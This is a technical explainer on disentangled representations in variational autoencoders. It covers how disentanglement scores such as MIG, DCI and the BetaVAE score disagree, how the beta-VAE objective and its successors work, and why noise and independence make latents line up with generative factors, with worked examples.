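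The tables can also disagree on details. In one well-disentangled Shapes3D model, object colour and size seemed to be the most entangled pair based on the tree importances, but viewing angle and wall colour did based on mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI summary, ideally computed from both tables.

The scores still disagree in more recent work. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compares several models on Shapes3D using five scores. DIP-VAE-II, a VAE variant, ranked first on DCI (0.867) and the FactorVAE score (0.996), but the beta-VAE ranked first on MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224). Some of this disagreement may be noise, since there were only three seeds per model, but a paper that reported only one of these scores could have ranked either model first.

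One response is to report several scores and say what each measures. *L-VAE* (2025) uses six, classing MIG and SAP as measures of compactness and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores as measures of modularity, with explicitness measured separately. Another response is to change what counts as a latent. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) first estimates a direction in the code for each factor, then computes versions of MIG and the FactorVAE score along those directions. The rotated face code would score very well if this method found the right directions. This is reasonable for testing whether the factors are separable, but it drops the requirement that a single latent be meaningful by itself.

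### Shared latents and hidden information

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, argue that the existing scores have two faults that reporting more of them would not fix. One is that the scores match each factor to its best latent separately, so two factors can be matched to the same latent. Their example uses blue and yellow squares and circles. Latent 1 is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and random for the other two combinations, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. Latent 2 is noise, so both factors are matched to latent 1.

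Now suppose latent 2 improves and predicts shape with 70% accuracy. The code is closer to having one latent for colour and one for shape. But the MIG for shape drops from 0.19 to 0.07, because latent 1 is still the best predictor of shape and the gap between it and latent 2 has shrunk. Mahon and colleagues calculate that DCI and SAP fall as well. They propose matching all the factors at once, with a different latent for each, and choosing the assignment with the highest total mutual information.

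The other fault is that MIG misses information that is present only in a combination of latents. Suppose two latents are each 0 or 1 at random, and an object is large exactly when they differ. Neither latent alone gives any information about size, but together they determine it. If a third latent also encodes size, MIG would be the same as if only that latent did. A score based on a predictor trained on all the latents could in principle detect the difference, depending on the predictor.

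Mahon and colleagues propose two new scores. Single-neuron classification measures how accurately the matched latent alone predicts its factor, adjusted for guessing. Neuron knockout is the difference in accuracy between two small neural networks, one trained to predict the factor from the full code and the other trained without the matched latent. If only the matched latent held information about the factor, accuracy should fall sharply without it. For their beta-VAEs on Shapes3D, the network was 99.8% accurate with the full code, and removing the matched latent lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points on average, so the other latents held most of the information the network needed.

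The paper also tests the new scores by measuring how well each score, old or new, predicts a model's accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and size. On Shapes3D, single-neuron classification had the highest correlation, at 0.85, followed by DCI completeness at 0.82, MIG at 0.80, neuron knockout at 0.71 and DCI disentanglement at 0.47. When results from three datasets were pooled, the two new scores had the highest correlations, but accuracy on the other two datasets was mostly near chance, so the pooled figures may partly reflect differences between datasets. The evidence for single-neuron classification is decent, though its lead over older scores on Shapes3D is small. Neuron knockout is better justified by the fault it detects than by these correlations.

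### The need for labels

Every score described here requires the true factors. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are the most demanding, because they also require new images with a chosen factor held fixed. Kim and Mnih note that this may be impossible when a dataset lacks some combinations of factor values, and that their FactorVAE score is unsuitable when the factors depend on one another. The table-based scores can use an ordinary sample of labelled images, but the sample has to be fairly large. Locatello and colleagues got similar results from repeated runs with 10,000 examples, and much less stable ones with 100.

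*GDLAM*, a paper on robot actions, groups modularity, MIG and DCI under the heading "label-free". The term can be misleading, because the paper computes all three scores against seven known components of the robot's movement. Kim and Mnih hoped that researchers would eventually develop a score that works without the true factors, and they saw scores like theirs as the standard for testing it.

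## How does the beta-weighted objective work, and what did it first achieve?

Scoring a beta-VAE requires labels, but training one does not. The training objective is that of the ordinary VAE with a single added number:

objective = E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

A larger beta makes everything the code contains more expensive.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in a preprint, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*. They were motivated by the view of some neuroscientists that the visual system learns by removing redundancy from what the eyes take in and separating it into statistically independent parts. They proposed that limiting the capacity of a VAE's code would have a similar effect.

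### From a cap to a price

Higgins and colleagues derive the objective from a constrained problem. The model should reconstruct images as well as possible while the KL divergence stays below a cap, ε:

maximise E[log p(x|z)] subject to KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) < ε

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective and weight it by a new number, called a Lagrange multiplier:

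F = E[log p(x|z)] − β (KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − ε)

Multiplying out the bracket produces a term βε. For a given β, this term does not depend on the networks, so dropping it does not change which networks are best. The remaining terms form the beta-VAE objective.

In the paper's appendix, the multiplier beta is the rate, at the optimum, at which the best possible reconstruction improves as the cap on KL divergence loosens. With a beta of 4, the model adds to its code until one more nat of KL divergence would improve the log-probability of the image by only 4 nats. Each cap has a matching value of beta.

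In practice, researchers choose beta and accept whatever KL divergence results. Higgins and colleagues say that nobody can calculate the best beta in advance, because the right cap on the divergence depends on the dataset and the architecture. With beta above 1, the objective is still a lower bound on the log-probability of the image, but a looser one than the ordinary VAE's.

### What one latent costs

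Suppose a latent's squared mean averages 1 over the dataset and its noise σ is 0.1. The formula for the penalty on a single latent gives

½ (1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) ≈ 2.3 nats per image

or 9.2 nats once multiplied by a beta of 4. An unused latent costs nothing. The model therefore does better with the latent than without it only if the latent improves reconstruction by more than 9.2 nats on average.

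That threshold can be expressed in pixels. The decoder for dSprites outputs the probability that each pixel is white. If it can do no better than 50:50 on a pixel, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At a beta of 4, the latent has to remove the uncertainty from at least 14 such pixels per image to be worth keeping, compared with 4 at a beta of 1. Horizontal position easily meets this threshold because misplacing a shape makes hundreds of pixels wrong, but the rotation of a small square might not meet it.

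The model can also keep the latent but make it noisier. Doubling the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the KL penalty by about 0.7 nats, or 2.7 when weighted by a beta of 4. The decoder then receives only a rough position, so it minimizes its expected error by producing a blurry average of the plausible images.

### Blur, lost factors and the inverted U

As beta keeps rising, latents stop carrying any information at all. Researchers call this posterior collapse, because the latent's posterior becomes identical to the prior for every image. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, worked out exactly when it happens if the encoder and decoder are both linear. A direction of variation in the data survives in the code only if

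variance along the direction > β × decoder noise variance

The noise in a latent grows with the square root of beta until it reaches 1, where the latent carries no information about the input. If the data's variance along the direction that the latent encodes is 8 and the decoder noise variance is 1, the latent's noise is 0.35 at a beta of 1, 0.71 at a beta of 4, and 1 at a beta of 8.

The linear theory also predicts the behaviour of nonlinear models fairly well. Wang and Ziyin trained VAEs with five latents on the MNIST handwritten digits and raised beta past the predicted threshold for each latent. The generated digits became blurrier and less varied as latents stopped carrying information. At a beta of about 5, the model produced the same image every time.

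Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, give a threshold above which every latent is lost: beta times the decoder noise variance must exceed the data's largest variance along any direction. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they predicted a critical beta of about 22, and the KL divergence of a convolutional VAE fell to zero near that value. More training does not help once beta is above the threshold, at least in the linear case that *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) analyses.

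All of these thresholds depend on how much a direction changes the pixels, not on whether it means anything to a person, so factors that barely affect the pixels collapse first. Some collapse is useful, though. Wang and Ziyin point out that dropping weak directions can remove noise, and the best-known dSprites model used only five of its ten latents.

Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rises and then falls as beta increases. With a low beta, the code has room to spread each factor over several latents. With a very high beta, they argue, the code has too little capacity for all the factors and has to combine several of them. The results on collapse suggest that the model may instead drop the weaker factors and keep the stronger ones cleanly separated. A model that had lost two of four factors would still get a BetaVAE score of about 75%, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish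 the two explanations.

Codes with more latents also needed a higher beta to reach their best disentanglement, even after adjusting for their size. Reconstruction quality did not help to find the best beta, because the sharpest images often came from entangled codes.

### The code as a noisy channel

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) address why limiting a code's capacity should also disentangle it. They treat each latent as a noisy communication channel. The encoder transmits a mean, the channel adds noise, and the decoder must reconstruct the image from the noisy values. The average KL divergence is an upper limit on how much information gets through per image.

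When the limit is tight, the posteriors of different images have to overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that could equally well have come from another image. Mistaking a heart for one in the opposite corner causes much more reconstruction error than mistaking it for one a pixel to its left. The error is therefore lowest when similar images have similar codes.

Burgess and colleagues illustrate this with images of a soft-edged blob that can move in two directions. An ordinary VAE spread the blob's position over four latents, and at some points a small change in a latent made the blob jump or produced two blobs. A beta-VAE with a beta of 150 used two latents, each of which moved the blob smoothly in one direction. Smoothness alone does not explain why each latent matched one direction, since a rotated code can be just as smooth.

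The channel view also predicts the order in which factors enter the code. With very little capacity, the model should encode whatever improves reconstruction most per nat, which in dSprites is position. Extra capacity should go towards more precise positions until added precision improves reconstruction less per nat than encoding another factor, such as scale.

To test this, Burgess and colleagues trained a decoder on the true dSprites factors, each sent through its own noisy channel. Training adjusted how strongly each factor came through, while the total KL divergence rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the two position factors shared the capacity equally and the others got none. Scale began to enter at about 6 nats. The reconstructions changed as follows:

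| Total KL divergence | Factors visible in the reconstructions |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | Position |
| 7.3 nats | Position, scale |
| 15.4 nats | Position, scale, shape |
| 23.8 nats | Position, scale, shape, rotation |

This is good evidence about which factors are worth encoding first, but not evidence that a VAE will separate them, because this decoder received them already separated.

The KL divergence of 23.8 nats considerably overstates the information in the code, since picking out one of 737,280 images takes only ln 737,280, or 13.5 nats. The excess arises because the penalty also increases with any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior.

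### A capacity target that rises during training

Burgess and colleagues turned this picture into a new training method. It replaces the fixed price with a target for the KL divergence, C:

objective = E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

The experiments use a γ of 1,000, which is large enough to keep the KL divergence close to C throughout. For dSprites, C rises steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, C rises to 50 nats.

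With a fixed beta, a latent stops becoming more precise once another nat of KL divergence improves reconstruction by less than beta, so some blur remains however long training lasts. If the target C rises during training, the model can eventually encode the fine details. The penalty also pushes it to use more capacity whenever the KL divergence falls below C. This effectively returns to the constrained problem that Higgins and colleagues started from, with C in place of ε and a weight on the KL term that, in effect, falls during training.

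On a coloured version of dSprites, the resulting model had separate latents for vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation. Three more latents encoded colour, and the remaining two encoded nothing. Burgess and colleagues say the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye, but their only evidence for better disentanglement is latent traversals. The method also has more settings than the beta-VAE, since users must choose γ, the final value of C and how fast C increases.

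### The first dSprites results

The main experiment in the 2017 paper compared a beta-VAE with several other methods on dSprites. The beta-VAE used a beta of 4, and its encoder had two layers of 1,200 units each and produced ten latents. Higgins and colleagues used the BetaVAE score with four factors, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | BetaVAE score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
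| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% |
| PCA, ten components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| ICA | 42.03% |

The beta-VAE matched DC-IGN, a semi-supervised method whose training uses some knowledge of the factors to assign them to particular latents. It beat by a wide margin the unsupervised methods, including InfoGAN, which trains an image generator so that another network can recover some of the generator's inputs from the image.

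In the beta-VAE's learned code, one latent encoded horizontal position, one vertical position and one scale. Two more encoded rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine that followed each shape's symmetry. No latent was devoted to shape, but this did not affect the 99.23% score, which covers only the other four factors. Higgins and colleagues call the representation "good (while not perfect)".

The most surprising result in the table is that PCA easily beat InfoGAN and the ordinary VAE, even though it is a linear method over a century old and its ten components captured only 60.8% of the variation in the pixels. The linear classifier that predicts exact factor values helps explain this. Using the PCA components, it got the horizontal position right 61% of the time, more often than with the beta-VAE's code. But it got the rotation right only 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

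PCA thus got 84.9% on a test of four factors while encoding almost nothing about one of them. This is probably due in part to a flaw that Kim and Mnih later identified, which lets the classifier recognise a missing factor by elimination. The dataset may also have helped, since a single white shape on a black background suits a linear method. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, suspect that dSprites is "too easy" for this reason. The beta-VAE beats the ordinary VAE by 38 percentage points but PCA by only 14, and PCA seems the more informative baseline.

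### Which runs the scores include

According to the appendix, Higgins and colleagues got these scores by training each model with ten seeds and scoring each trained copy three times, with a newly initialised classifier each time. They then discarded the lower half of the thirty scores and reported the rest, explaining that a few runs had diverged during training.

Removing failed runs can be reasonable, but this rule removes the lower half of the scores whether or not any run failed. If six of the ten copies scored 99% and the other four scored 60%, the reported result would be 99%. The paper's ± 0.1 points for the beta-VAE is also the spread among only the better half. That makes it a poor guide to how a single training run will score, since someone without labels can't tell which half a run belongs to.

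The paper applied the same rule to all its scores, not just the beta-VAE's, but the rule helps a method most when its results vary a lot between seeds. When Fil and colleagues repeated the experiment and kept every run, the beta-VAE averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and PCA also averaged 89%.

### Faces and chairs

Higgins and colleagues also trained beta-VAEs on three datasets without computing any scores. One was celebA and the others were computer-generated pictures of chairs and faces. The best beta varied enormously. To compare values, they suggest multiplying beta by the number of latents and dividing by the number of pixel values in an image, which gives the last column here:

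| Dataset | Beta | Latents | Pixel values | Normalised beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 4 | 10 | 4,096 | 0.01 |
| 3D chairs | 5 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.04 |
| 3D faces | 20 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.16 |
| celebA | 250 | 32 | 12,288 | 0.65 |

Even the normalised values differ by a factor of more than 60, partly because of the decoder. The celebA model used a Gaussian decoder, which scores each pixel by its squared error divided by a noise variance. Li and colleagues show that beta and this variance matter only through their product. This is because dividing the whole objective by beta leaves an ordinary VAE whose decoder noise variance is beta times larger. A beta of 250 therefore means little without the noise variance.

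Fil and colleagues conclude that experiments with a squared-error loss cannot show that the beta-VAE is a better kind of model than the VAE. This seems right, though beta may still be a convenient way to find a good setting. The argument does not affect the dSprites result, because the decoder there predicted black or white pixels.

The evidence on faces and chairs consists of latent traversals. In the ordinary VAE, the latent that changed a chair's width also changed its legs, while the beta-VAE separated chair width, leg style and viewing angle. The beta-VAE also produced an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the dataset. On celebA, the ordinary VAE mixed the direction of the face with emotion and gender, while the beta-VAE learned latents for the direction of the face, emotion, hair style, skin colour and image saturation.

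These pictures are good evidence that a higher beta changed what the latents encode, but weaker evidence for ranking the methods. The images for InfoGAN and DC-IGN came from those methods' own papers, so the comparison used different starting images, and InfoGAN separated some factors, such as sunglasses, that the beta-VAE did not. Some latents are also labelled too generously. The paper lists one celebA latent as a discovered factor even though it turns an elderly man into a younger woman, and most people would call age and gender two properties.

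For data without labels, Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing beta by looking at traversals, so the chosen model's traversals are bound to look good and can't serve as an independent test. On dSprites, at least, the team found that the values chosen by eye were close to those that scored best.

### Setting beta automatically

Researchers later developed methods to avoid the search for beta. ControlVAE uses a feedback controller that adjusts beta during training until the KL divergence reaches a target. DynamicVAE does the same but starts from a high beta and lowers it. Both still need someone to choose the target. σ-VAE instead learns the decoder's noise variance.

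*L-VAE* learns the weights of both terms along with the rest of the network. Writing R for the reconstruction error and a and b for the learned numbers, its loss is

loss = R / a + KL / b + a + b

The terms a and b at the end stop the model from making the loss small by making both numbers huge. The effective beta is a / b. For a given R and KL, the loss is lowest when a = √R and b = √KL, so beta settles at √(R / KL), which depends only on the relative sizes of the two terms. No term in the loss measures disentanglement, so there is no particular reason for this value of beta to fall at the peak of the inverted U.

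The learned values of beta were modest, at 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on MPI3D (photographs of a robotic arm), and 2.34 and 0.95 on Falcor3D and Isaac3D, two sets of rendered indoor scenes. The Isaac3D value conflicts with the original advice that beta should generally be above 1, but Fil and colleagues also got their best scores on a simplified, computer-drawn version of MPI3D with a beta of 0.1. They suggest that on harder images a model has to reconstruct well before it can disentangle anything.

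On dSprites, L-VAE and a beta-VAE with a beta of 2 both had a BetaVAE score of 0.97, but L-VAE had a lower reconstruction error (21.1 vs. 25.0). On Falcor3D, a beta-VAE with a hand-picked beta of 4 scored higher than L-VAE on both BetaVAE (0.92 vs. 0.88) and FactorVAE (0.61 vs. 0.47).

The paper also reports results for ordinary beta-VAEs with beta fixed at the values L-VAE had learned. On dSprites, their MIG was 0.16, compared with 0.30 for L-VAE, which suggests that changing the weights during training helped. On the other three datasets, the fixed value gave a slightly higher BetaVAE score than L-VAE. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

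Learning beta did not remove the need for labels either. The experiments matched the number of latents to the number of labelled factors in each dataset and used the BetaVAE score on labelled validation images to choose the batch size and the stopping point for training.

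## Why do the latents line up with the factors?

A limit on capacity makes the code smooth, but it doesn't explain why one latent encodes horizontal position and another scale. One proposed explanation is statistical: the factors are independent, and the KL penalty pushes the latents towards independence. The other is geometric: the noise that a VAE adds to its code causes less reconstruction error when each latent changes the image in its own direction.

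### Three penalties in one

The KL penalty compares one image's posterior with the prior. Pooling the posteriors of all the images gives an overall distribution of codes, q(z), which researchers call the aggregate posterior. Chen and colleagues use it to split the average penalty into three terms:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first term is the mutual information between image and code, and the second is the total correlation. The third adds up how far each latent's overall distribution is from its standard Gaussian prior. The split comes from writing the ratio inside the KL divergence as a product:

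q(z|x) / p(z) = [q(z|x) / q(z)] × [q(z) / ∏ q(zⱼ)] × [∏ q(zⱼ) / ∏ p(zⱼ)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average of each logarithm is one of the three terms. This assumes only that the latents are independent under the prior, so p(z) = ∏ p(zⱼ).

The three terms of the KL divergence can differ greatly in size. When Burgess and colleagues sent the true dSprites factors through noisy channels, the final KL divergence exceeded the information in the code by at least 10 nats. The factors were independent of each other, as were the channels, so total correlation should have been zero. The excess must come from the third term, which only measures how closely each latent's distribution matches the prior's bell curve.

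Raising beta increases the weight on all three terms. Chen and colleagues claim that the beta-VAE succeeded because of the total correlation term. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih similarly argue that penalising mutual information more than an ordinary VAE does may be neither necessary nor desirable, because it removes information that the decoder needs. If they are right, a method that penalises only total correlation more heavily should disentangle with less blur.

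The role of the mutual information term is less clear. When Chen and colleagues removed its penalty, performance hardly changed. But Kim and Mnih point to a related autoencoder without this term, whose developers had to add noise to the encoder's inputs. This suggests that some limit on information is needed. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the term's role in disentanglement controversial.

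### Three ways to penalise dependence

Total correlation takes a lot of computation because the aggregate posterior is a mixture with one component per image (737,280 for dSprites) and changes at every training step. Three successors to the beta-VAE avoid this computation in different ways.

The beta-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with the split, applies beta to total correlation and leaves the other two terms at a weight of 1. It estimates the aggregate posterior from a small batch. For a code zᵢ drawn from the posterior of image i, with M images in the batch and N in the dataset, the estimate is

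q(zᵢ) ≈ (1 / NM) × Σⱼ q(zᵢ | xⱼ)

where j runs over the batch. The posterior of image i usually contributes far more at zᵢ than any other image's does. A random batch would nearly always miss image i and give an estimate close to zero, so the method makes sure to include it. The resulting estimate is biased, but it requires no extra network and no new settings.

On dSprites and a set of computer-drawn faces, the beta-TCVAE had higher MIG scores than the beta-VAE. As beta rose, it also modelled the images better than the beta-VAE, whose penalty on mutual information made its latents less useful at high values of beta.

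FactorVAE starts from the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The ordinary penalty already contains the total correlation once, so this is the beta-TCVAE objective with beta equal to 1 + γ. But FactorVAE estimates the total correlation differently, by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the encoder's codes from shuffled ones. The method shuffles each latent separately across the batch, so a shuffled code may take its first latent from one image and its second from another. Shuffling keeps each latent's own distribution but removes any dependence between latents.

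If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that a code is unshuffled, then

total correlation ≈ average of log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))]

over the unshuffled codes. When the latents are independent, the two sets look alike, D(z) is ½ everywhere, and the estimate is zero. Locatello and colleagues note that this method consistently underestimates the true value.

DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, instead pushes the covariance matrix of the code towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. DIP-VAE-I does this for the posterior means, and DIP-VAE-II for the sampled codes, which include the noise. With a diagonal posterior, the noise adds to each latent's variance but not to the covariance between latents, so both versions penalise the same covariances and differ only in which variances they push towards 1. The covariance penalty doesn't detect nonlinear dependence,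 such as one latent being the square of another.

None of these penalties is enough by itself. Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentangling, because a code in which every latent has collapsed to the prior has zero total correlation but contains no information. They therefore compare methods at similar reconstruction errors.

### Independent samples, correlated means

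Locatello and colleagues tested whether these methods make the latents independent. For each trained model, they encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian to the codes, and calculated its total correlation. They did this once with sampled codes and once with the posterior means, which people normally use as the representation.

As the penalty got stronger, total correlation generally fell in the sampled codes but generally rose in the means. The rise was substantial for the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE and milder for FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I was the clear exception, with low total correlation in the means throughout. DIP-VAE-II also kept it low on some datasets, including Shapes3D, but not on dSprites. The average mutual information between pairs of latents mostly followed the same pattern.

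Simple arithmetic shows how the two measurements can move apart. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the total correlation of a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ as

TC = ½ (log |diag Σ| − log |Σ|)

where the bars denote determinants and diag Σ keeps only the variances. For two latents with correlation r, this is −½ ln(1 − r²).

Suppose one latent is in full use, so its means have a variance of 0.99 and its noise has a variance of 0.01. A second latent has nearly collapsed, so these variances are reversed. If the two latents' means have a correlation of 0.9, the total correlation of the means is 0.83 nats. In the sampled codes, noise makes up most of the second latent's variance, so the correlation drops to 0.09 and the total correlation to 0.004 nats.

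A stronger penalty makes more latents collapse, so collapse is probably part of what Locatello and colleagues observed. It would also explain why the two versions of DIP-VAE differ. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every latent's means toward 1, which discourages collapse, while DIP-VAE-II allows a latent to be almost all noise.

If nearly collapsed latents cause most of the correlation, the finding is less damaging, because anyone using the code would probably ignore those latents. It still means that the training penalty can't guarantee independence in the representation that people study. The Gaussian fit uses only means and covariances, so a low value of the measure doesn't prove independence, though a high value is strong evidence of dependence.

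### Independence alone does not choose the axes

Even perfect independence would not explain why the latents line up with the factors. If the factors in the rotated face code are independent standard Gaussians, its mixed latents are too.

An encoder can rotate the position factors in dSprites and keep them independent, even though they are not Gaussian. Horizontal and vertical position are uniform over a square. Rotating them directly by 45 degrees would make them dependent, because the square becomes a diamond, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle. But the encoder can first transform each position to have a Gaussian distribution, as the third KL term encourages, and then rotate the result without making the coordinates dependent.

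Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give a further argument based on normalising flows. A flow is an invertible network that maps each data point to a code of the same size, which makes it possible to calculate the probability of the data exactly. With an independent prior, its training loss is

loss = constant + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

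where the constant depends only on the data. Total correlation is therefore one of only two things that training can reduce. If pressure towards independence were enough, flows should disentangle at least as well as VAEs.

They do much worse. Simon and colleagues generated artificial data from six independent factors and got these average scores:

| Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|
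| Flow | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| VAE | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Flow with a perpendicularity penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The penalty in the last row pushes the latents to change the data in perpendicular directions. This gives the penalised flow some advantage in the comparison, because the functions that generated the data had exactly this property. The plain flow's low score is stronger evidence. That model fitted the data about as well as the penalised flow, so poor training doesn't explain why its latents mix the factors.

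### How noise picks the axes

Unlike a plain flow, a VAE adds noise around every code. For a given image, the noise forms a cloud in code space. If the posterior can have any covariance matrix, the cloud can be an ellipse tilted at any angle. Rotating the code and counter-rotating the decoder then doesn't increase the loss, because the encoder can tilt the ellipse to match. A diagonal posterior allows only ellipses whose axes are parallel to the latents, so the encoder may be unable to produce the rotated ellipse.

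Rolínek and colleagues worked out why this favours some rotations over others. Their argument uses the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output pixel changes with each latent. Each latent has one column, whose length is how far the image moves in pixel space per unit of that latent and whose direction is the pattern of pixel changes.

With two latents and small noise, the squared reconstruction error that the noise adds is

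noise cost = |c₁|² σ₁² + |c₂|² σ₂²

where c₁ and c₂ are the columns and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. Reducing the noise raises the KL penalty. For latents that are already precise, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through −log(σ₁σ₂), and rotating the means leaves their part of the penalty unchanged. A fixed noise budget therefore means a fixed product σ₁σ₂, which can be called s.

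Suppose the decoder has singular values of 3 and 1. Then a unit step in one direction in code space moves the image by 3 units, a unit step in a perpendicular direction moves it by 1 unit, and the two pixel changes are also perpendicular.

If each latent follows one of these directions, the noise adds 9σ₁² + σ₂² to the reconstruction error. With the product σ₁σ₂ fixed at s, this sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens when σ₁ is a third of σ₂. Each term is then 3s, and the total is 6s.

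If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each latent becomes an equal mixture of the two factors, and both columns have length √5. The reconstruction error from the noise is then 5σ₁² + 5σ₂², which is lowest when the two noise levels are equal and comes to 10s. The model can no longer give more precision to the direction that needs it, because that direction is spread over both latents.

In general, the lowest cost is 2s times the product of the column lengths:

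| Rotation | Product of column lengths |
|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 |
| 10° | 3.30 |
| 22.5° | 4.12 |
| 45° | 5.00 |

The code rotated by 45 degrees would need less noise in its latents to bring its reconstruction error down to that of the aligned code. This would add ln(5/3), or about 0.51 nats, to the KL divergence per image, and the objective multiplies that increase by beta.

This pattern has a geometric explanation. The two columns are the sides of a parallelogram in pixel space, and rotating the code does not change the parallelogram's area. For a given area, the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides are perpendicular.

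Rolínek and colleagues extend the argument to any number of latents and to nonlinear decoders by treating the decoder as linear near each code. They fix the total KL divergence and the reconstructions from the latent means, then minimise the logarithm of the reconstruction error added by the sampling noise. At every minimum, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are perpendicular to one another for every image.

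The proof assumes that each latent is either precise or collapsed, which is realistic. On dSprites, the simplified KL formula that follows from this assumption stayed within 3% of the true value for 97.8% of training with five latents, and 90.6% with ten. The proof also assumes a squared-error reconstruction loss. The original dSprites model instead predicted whether each pixel was black or white, so the result applies to it only loosely.

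### From perpendicular columns to factors

With a linear decoder, this mechanism gives the same directions as PCA. With a nonlinear decoder, the VAE does something like PCA separately around each image. The mechanism doesn't involve the generative factors, so the latents will match them only if the factors change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

On dSprites, the latents often line up with the factors, and the pixel changes those factors produce are often perpendicular. Moving an upright square to the right pushes its right edge outward and its left edge inward, while enlarging it pushes both outward. The contributions of the two edges cancel in the dot product, so the two pixel changes are perpendicular. Moving the square up affects the top and bottom edges instead. Rotating it pushes half of each edge out and the other half in, which is perpendicular to all three of the other changes.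 The changes aren't perpendicular for every shape. For a tilted ellipse, moving right and moving up change many of the same pixels in related ways.

Perpendicular columns don't always determine which directions the latents encode. Moving a square one step right changes exactly as many pixels as moving it one step up. If both singular values are 3, the columns are perpendicular and the product of their lengths is 9 at every angle, so the noise doesn't favor horizontal and vertical over the two diagonals.

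Rolínek and colleagues tested such ties with an artificial dataset, in which two factors form a square that a linear function embeds in three dimensions. They varied how strongly one factor affects the data relative to the other and trained linear beta-VAEs. Their disentanglement score resembles MIG, but it uses prediction error instead of mutual information. The middle column applies the formula from the previous example to each ratio:

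| Ratio of the factors' effects | Extra KL cost of a 45° rotation | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 nats | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 nats | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 nats | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

When the factors had equal effects, each restart found a different, arbitrary rotation. PCA has the same problem with data spread evenly over a square, which has equal variance in every direction. A fairly small difference between the factors was enough to fix the axes, although at a ratio of 1.2 the results still varied a lot.

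Yet the beta-VAE of Higgins and colleagues did learn separate latents for horizontal and vertical position on dSprites. Independence may explain why it learned these axes rather than rotated ones. A linear model with a squared-error loss depends only on variances and covariances, which favor no direction in a square, just as in a disc. A nonlinear encoder also has to fit the whole distribution of codes to the prior. It can do this by stretching each latent separately if the latents follow the sides of the square, but if they follow the diagonals, it has to bend the axes to remove the dependence, and bent axes usually don't stay perpendicular.

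Simon and colleagues make a related point with the position of a ball on a field. Distance and angle from a fixed point, like horizontal and vertical coordinates, change the position in perpendicular directions everywhere, so geometry alone can't rule them out. But if the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, while distance and angle in general are not. They conclude that disentanglement needs both a local condition on how latents change the data and a global condition on how the factors combine. This is the most convincing account of the position latents, though other model features, such as convolutional layers that process images on a square grid, could also favour horizontal and vertical axes.

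### Allen's exact condition

The argument from column lengths is approximate, because it treats the noise as small and the decoder as locally linear. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts from an exact identity. For a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, the best Gaussian posterior for an image x satisfies

Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1 / βσ²) × E[ JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH ]

Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the noise in the code, and σ² is the variance of the decoder's pixel noise. d(z) is the decoder's output, J is the decoder's Jacobian, and H is the decoder's second derivatives. E is the average over the posterior.

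The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared column lengths, and the other entries are dot products between columns. For the rotated code in the earlier example, JᵀJ has 5s on the diagonal and 4s elsewhere. H is zero for a linear decoder, so the 4s make the best noise cloud a tilted ellipse.

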